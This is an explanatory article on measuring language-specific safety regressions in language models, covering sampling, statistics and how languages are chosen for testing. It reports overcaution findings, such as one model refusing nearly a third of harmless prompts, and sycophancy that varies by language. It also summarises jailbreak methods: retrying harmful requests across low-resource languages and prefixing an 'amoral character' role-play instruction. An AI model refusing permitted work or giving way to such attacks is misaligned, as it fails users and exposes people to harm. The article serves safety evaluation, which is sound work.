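# Testing language models for safety regressions language by language: choosing languages, sizing samples and reporting results

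## What a language slice measures and why an average can hide a drop

Before releasing a new version of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), a developer tests it on a fixed set of harmful prompts. A grader, usually another language model but sometimes a person, labels each response safe or unsafe. The developer then compares the share of unsafe responses with the share for the version already in use. If the model serves people in many languages, the set includes prompts in several of them, and a single average across those languages can hide a drop in safety in one.

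Suppose a developer runs such a test in seven languages and the new version gets exactly the same average score as the old one. The new version may behave as before in all seven languages, or it may have become slightly safer in six and much less safe in Hindi. Both would produce the same average, so the developer can't tell from it whether the model got worse in Hindi.

To find out, the developer has to score the Hindi prompts separately. A *language slice* is the part of a test set in one language, with its own score.

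### Two rates for each slice

The *failure rate* of a slice is the share of its harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely. For example, five unsafe answers to 500 harmful Hindi prompts is a failure rate of 1%. Some developers instead publish the harmless response rate, which here would be 99%. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of legitimate prompts that the model declines to answer. It is measured on a separate set of prompts, often ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

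A *regression* is a true worsening of either rate in one language between an older and a newer version. A test only estimates the rate, so a score can change even when the true rate has not, because of chance, a clumsy translation or an inconsistent grader.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the failure rate. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) presents a test in up to 60 languages that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones differing only in a few key phrases. On one set of translated prompts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had the same failure rate, 0.4%, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts and Qwen3.5-27B only 3.5%. Both refusal rates may be too high, because human reviewers accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, but the two models were tested on the same prompts. An update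 that raised a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 3.5% to 31.8% would be a serious regression for ordinary users that the failure rate would not reveal.

A low over-refusal rate can mislead too. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with copies that no longer refused, using harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in English and five other languages. Qwen3-32B seemed to lose little helpfulness to its safety training in some of these languages, but tests with harmful prompts showed that this was because its safeguards were failing to engage there. Protection and helpfulness also don't have to trade off against each other. In most of the non-English cases they examined, users got weaker protection than English speakers and also lost more helpfulness.

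Some of that lost helpfulness doesn't show up as over-refusal. On two of the three question sets, the models refused barely more often than their unrestricted copies, but a judge model rated many of their answers less useful, mostly because they were less practical or less thorough. So a steady over-refusal rate in Hindi shows that outright refusals haven't risen, but the answers may still have become less useful.

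### Why a regression can stay in one language

Models learn to refuse requests mostly in post-training. In this stage, which follows training on a huge body of text, developers train them on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. The published data for this is mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. Developers hope that a model that learns to refuse a request in English will also refuse it in Slovenian.

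Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this hope. They started from versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had largely stopped refusing, used examples in various mixes of 12 European languages to retrain them to refuse, and then gave them 1,400 harmful prompts in each language. After training on English examples alone, the large model (70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a failure rate of 0.05% in English, 0.36% in French and 1.4% in German. The rate was 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. The average over all 12 languages was 5.12%, far above the English rate and about a quarter of the Slovenian rate.

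Training on all 12 languages equally lowered the Slovenian failure rate to 1.47%. That run used twelve times as many examples as the English-only run, but volume alone is a less likely explanation for the improvement. A run with six times as many examples as the English-only run, all from six widely used languages, still had a Slovenian failure rate of 11.1%. The smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters), however, showed no comparable gap after English-only training, with a Slovenian failure rate of 2.1%. It also began answering many prompts in the wrong language.

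This experiment rebuilt safety behaviour almost from nothing, whereas a developer updating a finished model may be making a change that has nothing to do with safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to that case in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They gave six small models a short round of extra training on 1,000 harmless, everyday questions and answers in one of nine languages. They then tested each model with 440 harmful prompts in English, and also in the training language if it wasn't English. After training on Portuguese, Google's Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. In English, the versions of this model trained on other languages generally complied less often than the original, so a developer checking only English would have concluded that the update had made the model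 safer.

Hindi was among the nine languages, and its results were mixed. After training on Hindi, the smaller Gemma-3-1B complied with 42.0% of the Hindi prompts, up from 16.6%. Llama-3.2-1B's rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%, although it rose slightly, to 25.3%, with a gentler training setting. Qwen3-0.6B's rate dropped from 42.3% to 4.8%, but it may have fallen only because the training damaged the model, which also became less willing to answer ordinary requests. These models are tiny by current standards, and training on a single language is a crude kind of update, so the study doesn't show how often a leading developer's update would cause such changes. It does show that they can happen and that English results are a poor guide to whether they have.

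Other studies have mostly found the same. According to *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026), safety training in English sometimes failed to carry over to Italian and even made some models worse, although Italian is not a neglected language. Transfer can also be uneven for behaviors other than refusals. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency to agree with users whatever they claim, which developers also try to train away. In six models, the preference for agreeable answers was 11 to 36 percentage points stronger in languages almost absent from training data than in well-covered ones.

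English is not always the safest language, though. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the open model Olmo 3.1 failed on none of the original English prompts and 13.7% of the translated ones, but Llama 3.3 failed on 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. An older study, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024), tested five leading models of that time in the 24 official languages of the European Union. In two of the five, failures were more common in languages with a smaller share of web text. The other three showed no such pattern, and none of the five showed one for over-refusal. The developer in the example therefore has to measure Hindi rather than assume that it is worse than English, or that it is fine because English is.

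### What averaging does to a regression

With seven equally weighted languages, each language contributes one seventh of the average. If the failure rate in Hindi rises by 3 percentage points and nothing else changes, the average failure rate rises by 0.43 points. A 1-point rise in Hindi would double a failure rate that started at 1%, but it raises the average by only 0.14 points, which is easy to dismiss.

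If Hindi drops by 3 points and the other six languages each improve by half a point, an equally weighted average doesn't change. Unequal weights can also make a drop harder to see. If the developer pools all the prompts and Hindi supplies one in twenty, a 3-point drop in Hindi lowers the total by 0.15 points.

In one published example, the average improved while one language got much worse. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, compared ways of making models safer across ten languages. For one of the standard methods, they trained Qwen-3-8B on safe example answers, with prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table gives failure rates on one set of harmful prompts before and after that training. The average also includes English and Chinese.

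| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 13.97% | 6.03% |
| Vietnamese | 10.48% | 4.76% |
| Arabic | 12.70% | 3.81% |
| Korean | 13.33% | 5.71% |
| Thai | 9.52% | 2.54% |
| Bengali | 22.22% | 8.89% |
| Swahili | 94.92% | 96.19% |
| Javanese | 19.68% | 35.87% |
| Average of ten | 21.68% | 17.08% |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would have approved the update, even though Javanese had got worse by 16 points. Nine of the eleven existing methods that Qin and colleagues tried on this model lowered the average and raised the Javanese figure, some by only a point or two.

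The Javanese number is uncertain for two reasons. On a second set of harmful prompts, it fell slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%, and none of the nine methods raised it. Qin and colleagues also counted incoherent answers as failures, along with unsafe ones. This explains the very high Swahili figures, which come largely from a model that can barely write Swahili, and incoherent answers could also account for some of the Javanese rise.

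The reverse can also happen. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes a different round of safety training on the same model. The training data contained no Swahili or Javanese, and in these two languages incoherent answers became rarer while unsafe ones became more common by a similar amount. The model had become more coherent, and some of its newly coherent answers were harmful. (A Llama model in the same study became slightly safer in both languages.) A shift like this leaves the failure rate flat if incoherent answers count as failures, but looks like a regression if they count as safe. For languages that a model handles badly, it is best to report the share of incoherent answers separately and to count them the same way for both versions.

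### Telling a regression from chance

Scoring Hindi separately removes the dilution but creates a new problem because the slice is small. Suppose the true failure rate in Hindi is 1% for the old version and 2% for the new one. The developer draws 200 Hindi prompts for each version and gets exactly the expected counts, 2 unsafe answers from the old version and 4 from the new.

A *confidence interval* is a range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For these counts, a standard method gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 3.6% for the old version and 0.8% to 5.0% for the new one. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate. On this evidence, the new version could be several times worse than the old one, or no worse.

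A more direct check is to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap like this. If the two versions were equally safe, each of the six failures would be as likely to come from one as from the other, like a coin toss. Six tosses split 4–2 or more unevenly, in either direction, 69% of the time, so the observed split is ordinary. A split of 5–1 or worse would occur 22% of the time, and only a 6–0 split, at 3%, would be rare.

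The developer has to decide in advance how rare a result must be to raise a flag. This threshold is the *significance level*, usually 5%. It caps the rate of *false alarms*, in which the test flags a regression although nothing has changed. At 5%, with six failures in all, the developer would raise a flag only if all six came from the same version. The split was 4–2, so the developer raises no flag. Because the model really did get worse, this is a *missed regression*.

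*Statistical power* is the probability that a test flags a regression of a given size when the regression exists. For a rise from 1% to 2%, with 200 prompts per version, the power is about one in eight at best, so a test this size would probably miss it. The usual target is 80%, which still misses one in five real regressions of that size. The *minimum detectable change* is the smallest regression that the slice catches with the chosen power. Here it is a little over 5 percentage points, so Hindi would have to go from 1% to somewhere above 6% for the developer to have an 80% chance of noticing. Catching a rise from 1% to 2% with the same power would take thousands of prompts per version. A finding of "no significant change in Hindi" therefore means little unless the report also gives the minimum detectable change.

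Going back to the average doesn't help detect a regression in a single language, even though the average rests on 1,400 prompts per version instead of 200. If the languages fail at similar rates, pooling seven equal slices cuts the random scatter by a factor of about 2.6 (the square root of seven), but it cuts the Hindi regression by a factor of seven, making it harder to distinguish from the scatter. When an update makes the model worse in every language by the same amount, the average shows the full change with much less scatter, so it can reveal a decline too small to detect in any one slice.

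## How languages are ranked: resources, speakers, markets and scripts

The world has more than 7,000 languages, and detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% in just one of them takes thousands of prompts, so every developer leaves most languages out. Developers usually choose languages by how much text exists in them, how many people speak them, how many customers use the product in them, and what script they are written in. These criteria produce very different lists. For example, Hindi has more speakers than any language except English and Chinese, but fewer web pages than Bulgarian, which has about 8 million speakers.

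### Resources

Researchers call a language *high-resource* or *low-resource* depending on how much data exists for building language technology in it. This matters for safety because a model trained on little Swahili will probably understand Swahili requests less well, and it will have had fewer chances to learn which ones to refuse. Researchers commonly use one of two methods to sort languages into *resource tiers*, which are groups with similar amounts of data.

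Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) proposed the older classification in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled data (examples that people have annotated for some task) and unlabelled data (plain text) each language has. They measured labelled data by the number of datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, and unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages.

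| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Fijian, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 0.3 billion | Zulu, Swahili |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Bengali |
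| 4 | Underdogs | A lot of text, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Korean, Hindi |
| 5 | Winners | A lot of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, German |

Languages of similar size can have very different amounts of data. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. One has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 datasets, and the other has 5,500 articles and 2 datasets.

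The counting is crude, though. It ignores the size of a dataset and whether a person or a bot wrote a Wikipedia page. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in class 3 alongside Indonesian, probably because a bot wrote most of its Wikipedia. Some placements look odd. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) gives Slovene, an official language of the European Union, as an example of class 0, and Telugu, which has about 95 million speakers, as an example of class 1. The counts are also more than six years old. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising the classes according to how much web text each language has.

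The second system ranks languages by their share of Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web and publishes the result, which many developers use as training data. A language's share is the percentage of pages in a crawl that are mainly in that language. In *ChatGPT Beyond English*, Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023) called a language high-resource above 1%, medium between 0.1% and 1%, low between 0.01% and 0.1%, and extremely low below that. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the two upper cut-offs and called everything under 0.1% low. Many later studies use their set of harmful prompts, MultiJail, and often their three tiers as well. The cut-offs are powers of ten, and neither paper ties them to a point at which models start to behave differently.

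Still, the tiers do help predict safety failures. When Deng and colleagues tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 with 315 harmful prompts in each of nine non-English languages, it failed on 3.6% of them in the high tier, 4.1% in the medium tier and 10.2% in the low tier. Newer models have closed much of this gap. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites a recent study in which single translated messages mostly no longer worked against commercial models, but longer conversations in low-resource languages still drew harmful answers roughly 42% to 71% of the time. Models also tend to be more capable in languages with a larger share of the web. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested more than 50 models for *M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, and found that translation quality rose closely with the logarithm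 of web share (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

A similar pattern appears inside at least one model. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In each of 31 languages, they measured the internal activity that separates the model's normal helpful manner from its behaviour when playing a role, then compared the results with English. On a scale where 1 means identical, the high tier averaged 0.85, the medium tier 0.78 and the low tier 0.58. Two separate English measurements agreed at 0.97. But Chinese scored only 0.62, despite having one of the largest web shares. Web share is only a guess about what went into a particular model, and Alibaba's training data probably contains a higher proportion of Chinese than the web does, which complicates the comparison.

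Papers also disagree about which tier a language belongs in. Lai and colleagues classed Vietnamese as high-resource because it had 1.03% of pages in the crawl they used. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) gives it 0.99% and puts it in the medium tier. Deng and colleagues called Vietnamese high-resource, and Qin and colleagues kept that label in 2026. Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) counted only English and Chinese as high-resource in *Lingua-SafetyBench*, a test in ten languages for models that accept images as well as text. Vietnamese isn't one of the ten, but it wouldn't be high-resource under their rule. German isn't either, although it has a larger web share than Chinese (6.0% against 5.0% in a 2026 crawl).

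These choices can change a study's conclusion. Across 11 models, Shi and colleagues found an average failure rate of 39.3% in the two high-resource languages and 40.0% in the other eight. German and Japanese had two of the three highest rates. Under the web-share tiers, both would join the high-resource group, which could easily erase or reverse the 0.7-point gap.

Labels also go out of date. In 2023, Bengali was low-resource and Indonesian was medium, but when Yoo and colleagues applied the same thresholds to a crawl from November 2024, Bengali came out medium and Indonesian high. A study that copies the 2023 labels will therefore classify these languages differently from one that recalculates them, even though both use the same thresholds.

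The dispute over Swahili is about what should count as a resource. Its web share was 0.008% in 2023, which makes it extremely low-resource for Lai and colleagues and low-resource for Deng and colleagues. Onuoha and colleagues, who audited safety datasets in August 2026, nevertheless treated it as mid-resource, between Hausa and French. They accept that its web share is low, but argue that Swahili is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa and that a developer looking for safety data will find it in more datasets than Hausa. On most of the dataset problems they examined, Swahili did fall between the other two. Both labels are reasonable, because web share better indicates how well a model understands Swahili, while the number of datasets better indicates how hard a Swahili slice will be to build.

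Hindi's label depends on how languages are ranked. It is in Joshi's class 4, one below the top, and in the medium tier with 0.16% of web pages. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) classifies it as low-resource, based on its share of websites divided by its share of the world's native speakers.

The share depends on how one counts. W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys websites, counts sites and puts Spanish (6.1%) just ahead of German (6.0%). Burkert and colleagues count pages and put German (5.98%) ahead of Spanish (4.66%). Counts that allow only one language per site also miss most versions of multilingual sites. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each.

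The crawl is also not a neutral sample. Common Crawl has started some crawls from lists that include millions of pages in 130 less-represented languages, and Skrenta (2026), in its *Q2 2026 Update*, describes continuing work on languages often neglected in large web datasets. A language's share can therefore rise because Common Crawl made more effort to find pages in it. The program that detects each page's language recognises about 160 languages, so thousands have no recorded share. It is still unclear how well such programs work on web text, and Common Crawl has released a benchmark to test them in 109 languages, *CommonLID* (2026). According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), a report on the automated analysis of non-English content, web data in smaller languages is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all.

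### Speakers

Ranking languages by web share favours those whose speakers publish a lot online, which are not always the ones with the most speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Japanese has 5.6% of Common Crawl pages and 1.5% of the world's speakers, while Arabic has 0.7% of the pages and 4.1% of the speakers. Japanese therefore has about 22 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Ranking by speakers instead moves Arabic, Hindi and Bengali up and Japanese and German down.

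A speaker count can include only people who grew up with a language (first-language speakers) or also those who learned it later (total speakers). English has the most total speakers, about 1.5 billion, followed by Chinese with 1.1 billion and Hindi with 600 million. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* gives English only 380 million first-language speakers and Hindi 350 million. By that count, Chinese and Spanish rank above English, and Hindi is just behind it.

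Counting only first-language speakers most understates the languages that many people share as a second language. Joshi and colleagues list 18 million speakers of Swahili, while Lai and colleagues, who include second-language speakers, list 71 million. Indonesian is undercounted in the same way. The total number of speakers is therefore a better starting point for estimating how many people might use a chatbot in a language. The first-language count is closer to the number of people who would struggle to switch languages if the model became unsafe in theirs. It is still a poor measure, because many first-language speakers of Hindi, for example, also know English.

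All of these figures are rough. Deng and colleagues give Bengali 285 million native speakers, while Lai and colleagues give it 272 million speakers in total. These can't both be right, since the total includes native speakers. For Arabic, Lai and colleagues give a total of 274 million, and Burkert and colleagues give 370 million. The gap may depend on whether the count covers Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, or all the spoken varieties together. A difference of one or two places in the ranking therefore means little.

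Even an accurate count of speakers is a poor guide to how many of them go online or which language they use there. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but Burkert and colleagues put it in their lowest resource tier because the Philippine internet is largely in English.

### Markets

A developer can also rank languages by how many conversations, users or paying customers it has in each, since a regression in a heavily used language reaches more people. The best data for this are the developer's own logs, which outsiders can't see. Some developers publish usage figures by country, but people in one country may write in several languages. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender, found Hindi in 46% of its sample of Indian comments and Bengali in 5%. In the Kenyan sample, 51% contained Swahili. If chatbot users in India write like these commenters, counting them all as Hindi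 users would overestimate Hindi use by a factor of about two.

Public collections of chatbot conversations record the language of each conversation directly, but their users are unusual. Researchers built WildChat, one of the best known, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who let them publish the conversations. Such an offer attracts people who can't get ChatGPT elsewhere or can't afford it, so their languages probably make up a larger share of the collection than of ordinary use.

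Private logs understate demand for languages that the model handles badly, because people avoid using them, and better sampling can't fix this. Suppose 100 people would prefer to write to a chatbot in Hindi, but its Hindi answers are poor and 70 of these people also know English. If those 70 switch to English, the logs contain only 30 Hindi users. The developer concludes that there is little demand for Hindi and spends little on it, so the answers stay poor and the 70 keep writing in English. This is a *selection effect*, because how well the model handles Hindi partly determines who appears in the logs as a Hindi user.

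The effect matters more for safety than for revenue. The 30 people who still write in Hindi mostly have no good alternative, so a regression would affect the users least able to avoid it. It might also drive some of them away, which would lower Hindi's usage figures and make the language seem even less worth testing.

Usage is a poor guide to deliberate misuse too, since an attacker with a translation program can choose whichever language has the weakest safeguards, even one with almost no ordinary users. Deng and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries each harmful request in several languages and succeeds if any of them works. Against GPT-4 in 2023, this attack succeeded for 27.3% of requests, compared with an average of 6.0% when each of the nine non-English languages was used alone. With only three low-resource languages, it succeeded for 22.9%.

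One public sign of commercial priority is where developers spend their effort. Burkert and colleagues reserve their top tier for ten languages that, in their judgement, get dedicated post-training and evaluation from every major developer. Korean and Arabic are among them, although Czech and Indonesian have larger web shares. The tier reflects what developers consider worthwhile, and if they base that on usage, it also reflects the selection effect.

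### Scripts

Researchers often check that a test covers several writing systems. Four of the five earlier image-based safety benchmarks that Shi and colleagues compared with their own had no text outside the Latin alphabet. Adding scripts does not necessarily add low-resource languages, though. Japanese is written in non-Latin scripts but has one of the largest web shares, while some low-resource languages, such as Swahili, use the Latin alphabet.

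Some languages are written in more than one script, and a model may handle each script differently. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) reports separate scores for Meitei, a language of north-east India, in Bengali script and in its own script. Scores were higher in its own script in all five set-ups, and the largest gap was 50% against 27%. The scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests the test had only 30 questions, so chance could explain much of the difference.

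Scripts also affect how a model processes text. A *tokeniser* first cuts the text into pieces called tokens. Strings that are common in the tokeniser's training text become single tokens, and rarer ones break into several, so a sentence in Bengali or Thai often takes more tokens than its English translation. This raises the cost of a test and can distort its result. Shi and colleagues, for example, stopped answers after 256 tokens in all ten languages. If a language needs twice as many tokens per sentence as English, that limit leaves room for half as much text, and an answer may end before it reaches the harmful part, making the model look safer in that language than it is.

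Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, for example *aap kaise hain* ("how are you"), instead of Devanagari, its standard script. Romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling, and a slice written entirely in Devanagari doesn't test it. In *GENDIS*, the language model that labelled the comments sometimes put romanised local languages under "Other". A developer whose logs contain the same error will underestimate how much Hindi its users write, and may rank Hindi too low by market.

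Dialects create a similar gap between the test and its users. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard, so they left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards, two scripts and no common authority. They kept Arabic, but in its formal written form, which differs from what people speak. These rules suit a grammar test, which needs agreed right answers, but a safety test that adopted them would leave out many people whose languages lack official support. Formal Arabic prompts may also fail to reflect how an Egyptian teenager writes to a chatbot.

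People also mix languages within a message, and such prompts are hard to assign to a slice. In one test, Deng and colleagues put an English instruction to play an amoral character before harmful requests in other languages. Failure rates differed less between tiers than without the instruction. Yoo and colleagues later translated the instruction too, because their model often answered in English when the instruction was in English. A mixed prompt may therefore partly test the model's English behaviour. Mixed prompts are worth including if users write that way, but their results belong under their own heading, separate from those for a single language such as Hindi.

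### Ten languages by all four criteria

The table lists ten languages in order of web share, with ranks among these ten in brackets. Web shares and total speakers come from Burkert and colleagues, except the figures with an asterisk, which are 2023 figures from Lai and colleagues. The classes come from Joshi and colleagues. For markets, the table shows only whether a language is in Burkert and colleagues' top tier, and a "no" may only mean that their benchmark doesn't cover the language. A developer with its own usage figures should use those instead, though they will understate demand for languages its model handles badly.

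German falls from second by web share to eighth by speakers, and Hindi rises from eighth to third. Only English, Spanish and Swahili have the same rank by both measures.

| Language | Web share | Total speakers (millions) | Class | Top tier for developer investment | Usual script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% (1) | 1,500+ (1) | 5 | Yes | Latin |
| German | 5.98% (2) | 135 (8) | 5 | Yes | Latin |
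| Chinese | 4.99% (3) | 1,100 (2) | 5 | Yes | Chinese characters |
| Spanish | 4.66% (4) | 560 (4) | 5 | Yes | Latin |
| Indonesian | 1.10% (5) | 200 (7) | 3 | No | Latin |
| Korean | 0.84% (6) | 80 (9) | 4 | Yes | Hangul |
| Arabic | 0.65% (7) | 370 (5) | 5 | Yes | Arabic, sometimes Latin |
| Hindi | 0.16%* (8) | 602* (3) | 4 | No | Devanagari, often Latin |
| Bengali | 0.09%* (9) | 272* (6) | 3 | No | Bengali, often Latin |
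| Swahili | 0.008%* (10) | 71* (10) | 2 | No | Latin |

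## Turning the rankings into a list of languages to test

Suppose the developer can test only 12 languages. The top 12 by web share would leave out Hindi, Bengali and Swahili. The top 12 by number of speakers would include Hindi and Bengali but still leave out Swahili.

Most test builders therefore choose languages by hand. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. The institutes chose ten languages that varied in resource level and in which they had fluent speakers. *M3Kang* (2026), a mathematics benchmark in 108 languages, compares models in 16 of them, chosen to vary in web share and language family. Both lists are sensible, but good results on them are weak evidence about the languages left out.

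A better procedure starts with the languages of the developer's main markets and any language with a known safety problem. The developer then fills the remaining places by a fixed rule, either choosing languages as different as possible from those already on the list or drawing them at random.

### Languages to include with certainty

Main markets come first because a regression there reaches the most people. The developer can identify them from its own logs, which are a better guide than public collections of chatbot conversations. *Whose Facts Count* (2026) found that 76% of a sample of 600 conversations from one such collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, were in English, the language of an estimated 26% of internet users. Hindi accounts for an estimated 4.8% of users, which would correspond to about 29 of the 600 conversations, but only one was in Hindi.

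A language counts as high-risk if earlier versions of the model, or similar models, failed more often in it, or if developers have little safety data for it. Swahili and Hausa qualify for the second reason. Onuoha and colleagues found no safety data on self-harm or sexual content originally written in either language. Hausa is harder to test than Swahili. When one project used the same process to translate material into both languages, the Swahili comfortably passed the project's quality threshold, but some of the Hausa did not.

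But a list of known risks depends on which languages people have tested. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. It counted only about 25 cases of a dataset testing safety or toxicity in a particular language, nearly all in better-resourced languages. An untested language can't have a bad record, so past results shouldn't decide the remaining places on the list.

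A clean result in Hindi is only weak evidence that a model is safe in neighbouring languages such as Telugu or Odia. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and a grader sorted the answers into four categories. The answers to all 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time. This figure is low partly because the standard is demanding. Even if each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. Some of the mismatches are also grading errors.

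### Filling the remaining places for diversity

Linguists in typology, the field that compares the structure of languages, have long had to choose small samples from thousands of languages. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, adapted these sampling methods for testing language models. They used Grambank, a database that describes the grammar of 2,467 language varieties, such as whether a language has articles or puts numerals before nouns.

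Ploeger and colleagues coded each language's grammar as 209 yes-or-no values. To measure the distance between two languages, they counted the values that differ, scaled the count up to allow for missing data, and took the square root. If Grambank records 150 of the values for both languages and they differ on 60, the scaled count is 60 × 209/150, or about 84, and the distance is about 9.1. Taking one language from each family is simpler but can still select languages with similar grammar, because for 32% of the languages in Grambank, the most similar language belongs to a different family.

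There are far too many possible lists to compare them all, so Ploeger and colleagues used a *greedy algorithm*, which adds the best available language at each step and never goes back:

1. For each language in the pool, add up its distances to all the others. Start the list with the language that has the largest total.
2. Add the language furthest from that one.
3. For each remaining language, find the distance to the *nearest* language already on the list. Add the language for which this distance is largest.
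4. Repeat step 3 until the list is full.

This version is called MaxMin because it maximises the minimum distance. In a second version, MaxSum, step 3 adds the language with the largest *total* distance to those on the list. MaxSum favours outliers, even if some of them resemble each other. A developer that has already chosen some languages skips the first two steps and starts from that list.

To check the methods, Ploeger and colleagues used a task in which models sort Bible verses by topic in 1,506 languages. One model, XLM-R Large, averaged 10.1% accuracy overall, but 59.7% on the 20 languages that researchers most often use when they claim a diverse selection. Sets of 20 languages chosen by MaxMin, by MaxSum or at random came much closer to the overall average. Accuracy was 13.6% with MaxMin and 5.9% with MaxSum, and it averaged 12.4% over ten random draws. Because MaxSum's set gave the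 lowest accuracy, the method suits a developer looking for the worst case.

That experiment measured capability, but safety regressions may depend more on how much safety training the model received in a language than on the language's grammar. The algorithm works with any measure of distance, however, so a developer can include script, region or web share. The developer should also narrow the pool first, since Ploeger and colleagues' method recommended adding Tariana, a language of the remote north-west Amazon, to three of five existing benchmarks. They suggest limiting the pool according to speakers' needs and the data available.

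If a developer tests a diverse list of languages and finds no regressions, it can report that result for a set of widely differing languages, but it can't use the result to estimate what share of the untested languages is also free of regressions. That estimate would require choosing the languages at random.

### Filling them by random draw

A random draw does allow such a statement. Statisticians call it *probability sampling* when every language in the pool has a known chance of selection. (Ploeger and colleagues follow linguists in using the term for samples of unrelated languages. They use MaxMin for this, which involves no chance.)

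Languages should be drawn separately from each resource tier. Joshi and colleagues put 88% of the languages they classified in the lowest class, so a single draw from the full set would select mostly languages from that class.

Suppose the developer draws ten languages at random from a large tier and none of them has regressed. If a share *p* of the tier had regressed, the chance of drawing no regressed languages would be (1 − *p*)^10. For *p* = 26%, this is 0.74^10, or just under 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 26% of the tier has regressed.

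| Languages drawn, none regressed | Share of the tier that could still have regressed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The limit is lower in a small tier. If the ten come from a tier of 28 languages, the size of Joshi and colleagues' class 3, at most 5 of the 28 (18%) could have regressed.

It also depends on how the developer carries out the draw. If the developer draws a language for which it has no translator and swaps in a more convenient one, the calculation no longer holds. It should remove such languages before the draw and accept that the limit doesn't cover them. The limit also doesn't cover main markets or high-risk languages that the developer included without a draw. The 26% is a share of languages, not people, so the languages that regressed could include the largest in the tier.

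The calculation also assumes that the test detects every regression. If each slice has 80% power, the limit rises from 26% to 32%. With 200 prompts per version, the power to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% is only about one in eight. Even if every language in the tier had got worse by that much, all ten slices would show no regression about a quarter of the time, so that result would set no limit.

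A hand-picked list does not support such a limit, however many languages it contains. The people who chose it probably favoured languages with good data and available translators, and the model may be safest in those languages.

### A list of twelve

Suppose the developer's main markets use English, Spanish, French, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. The developer adds Swahili and Hausa as high-risk languages, which leaves four places on the list. It has translators for eight other languages.

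One measure of distance, simple enough to calculate by hand, is how many of four features differ between two languages: family, script, region and usual order of subject (S), verb (V) and object (O). English and Russian differ only in script, so their distance is 1. The last column gives each candidate's distance to the nearest of the eight languages already chosen.

| Candidate | Family | Script | Region | Word order | Distance to nearest |
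|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Koreanic | Hangul | East Asia | SOV | 3 |
| Thai | Tai-Kadai | Thai | South-East Asia | SVO | 3 |
| Turkish | Turkic | Latin | Middle East | SOV | 3 |
| Amharic | Afro-Asiatic | Ethiopic | Sub-Saharan Africa | SOV | 2 |
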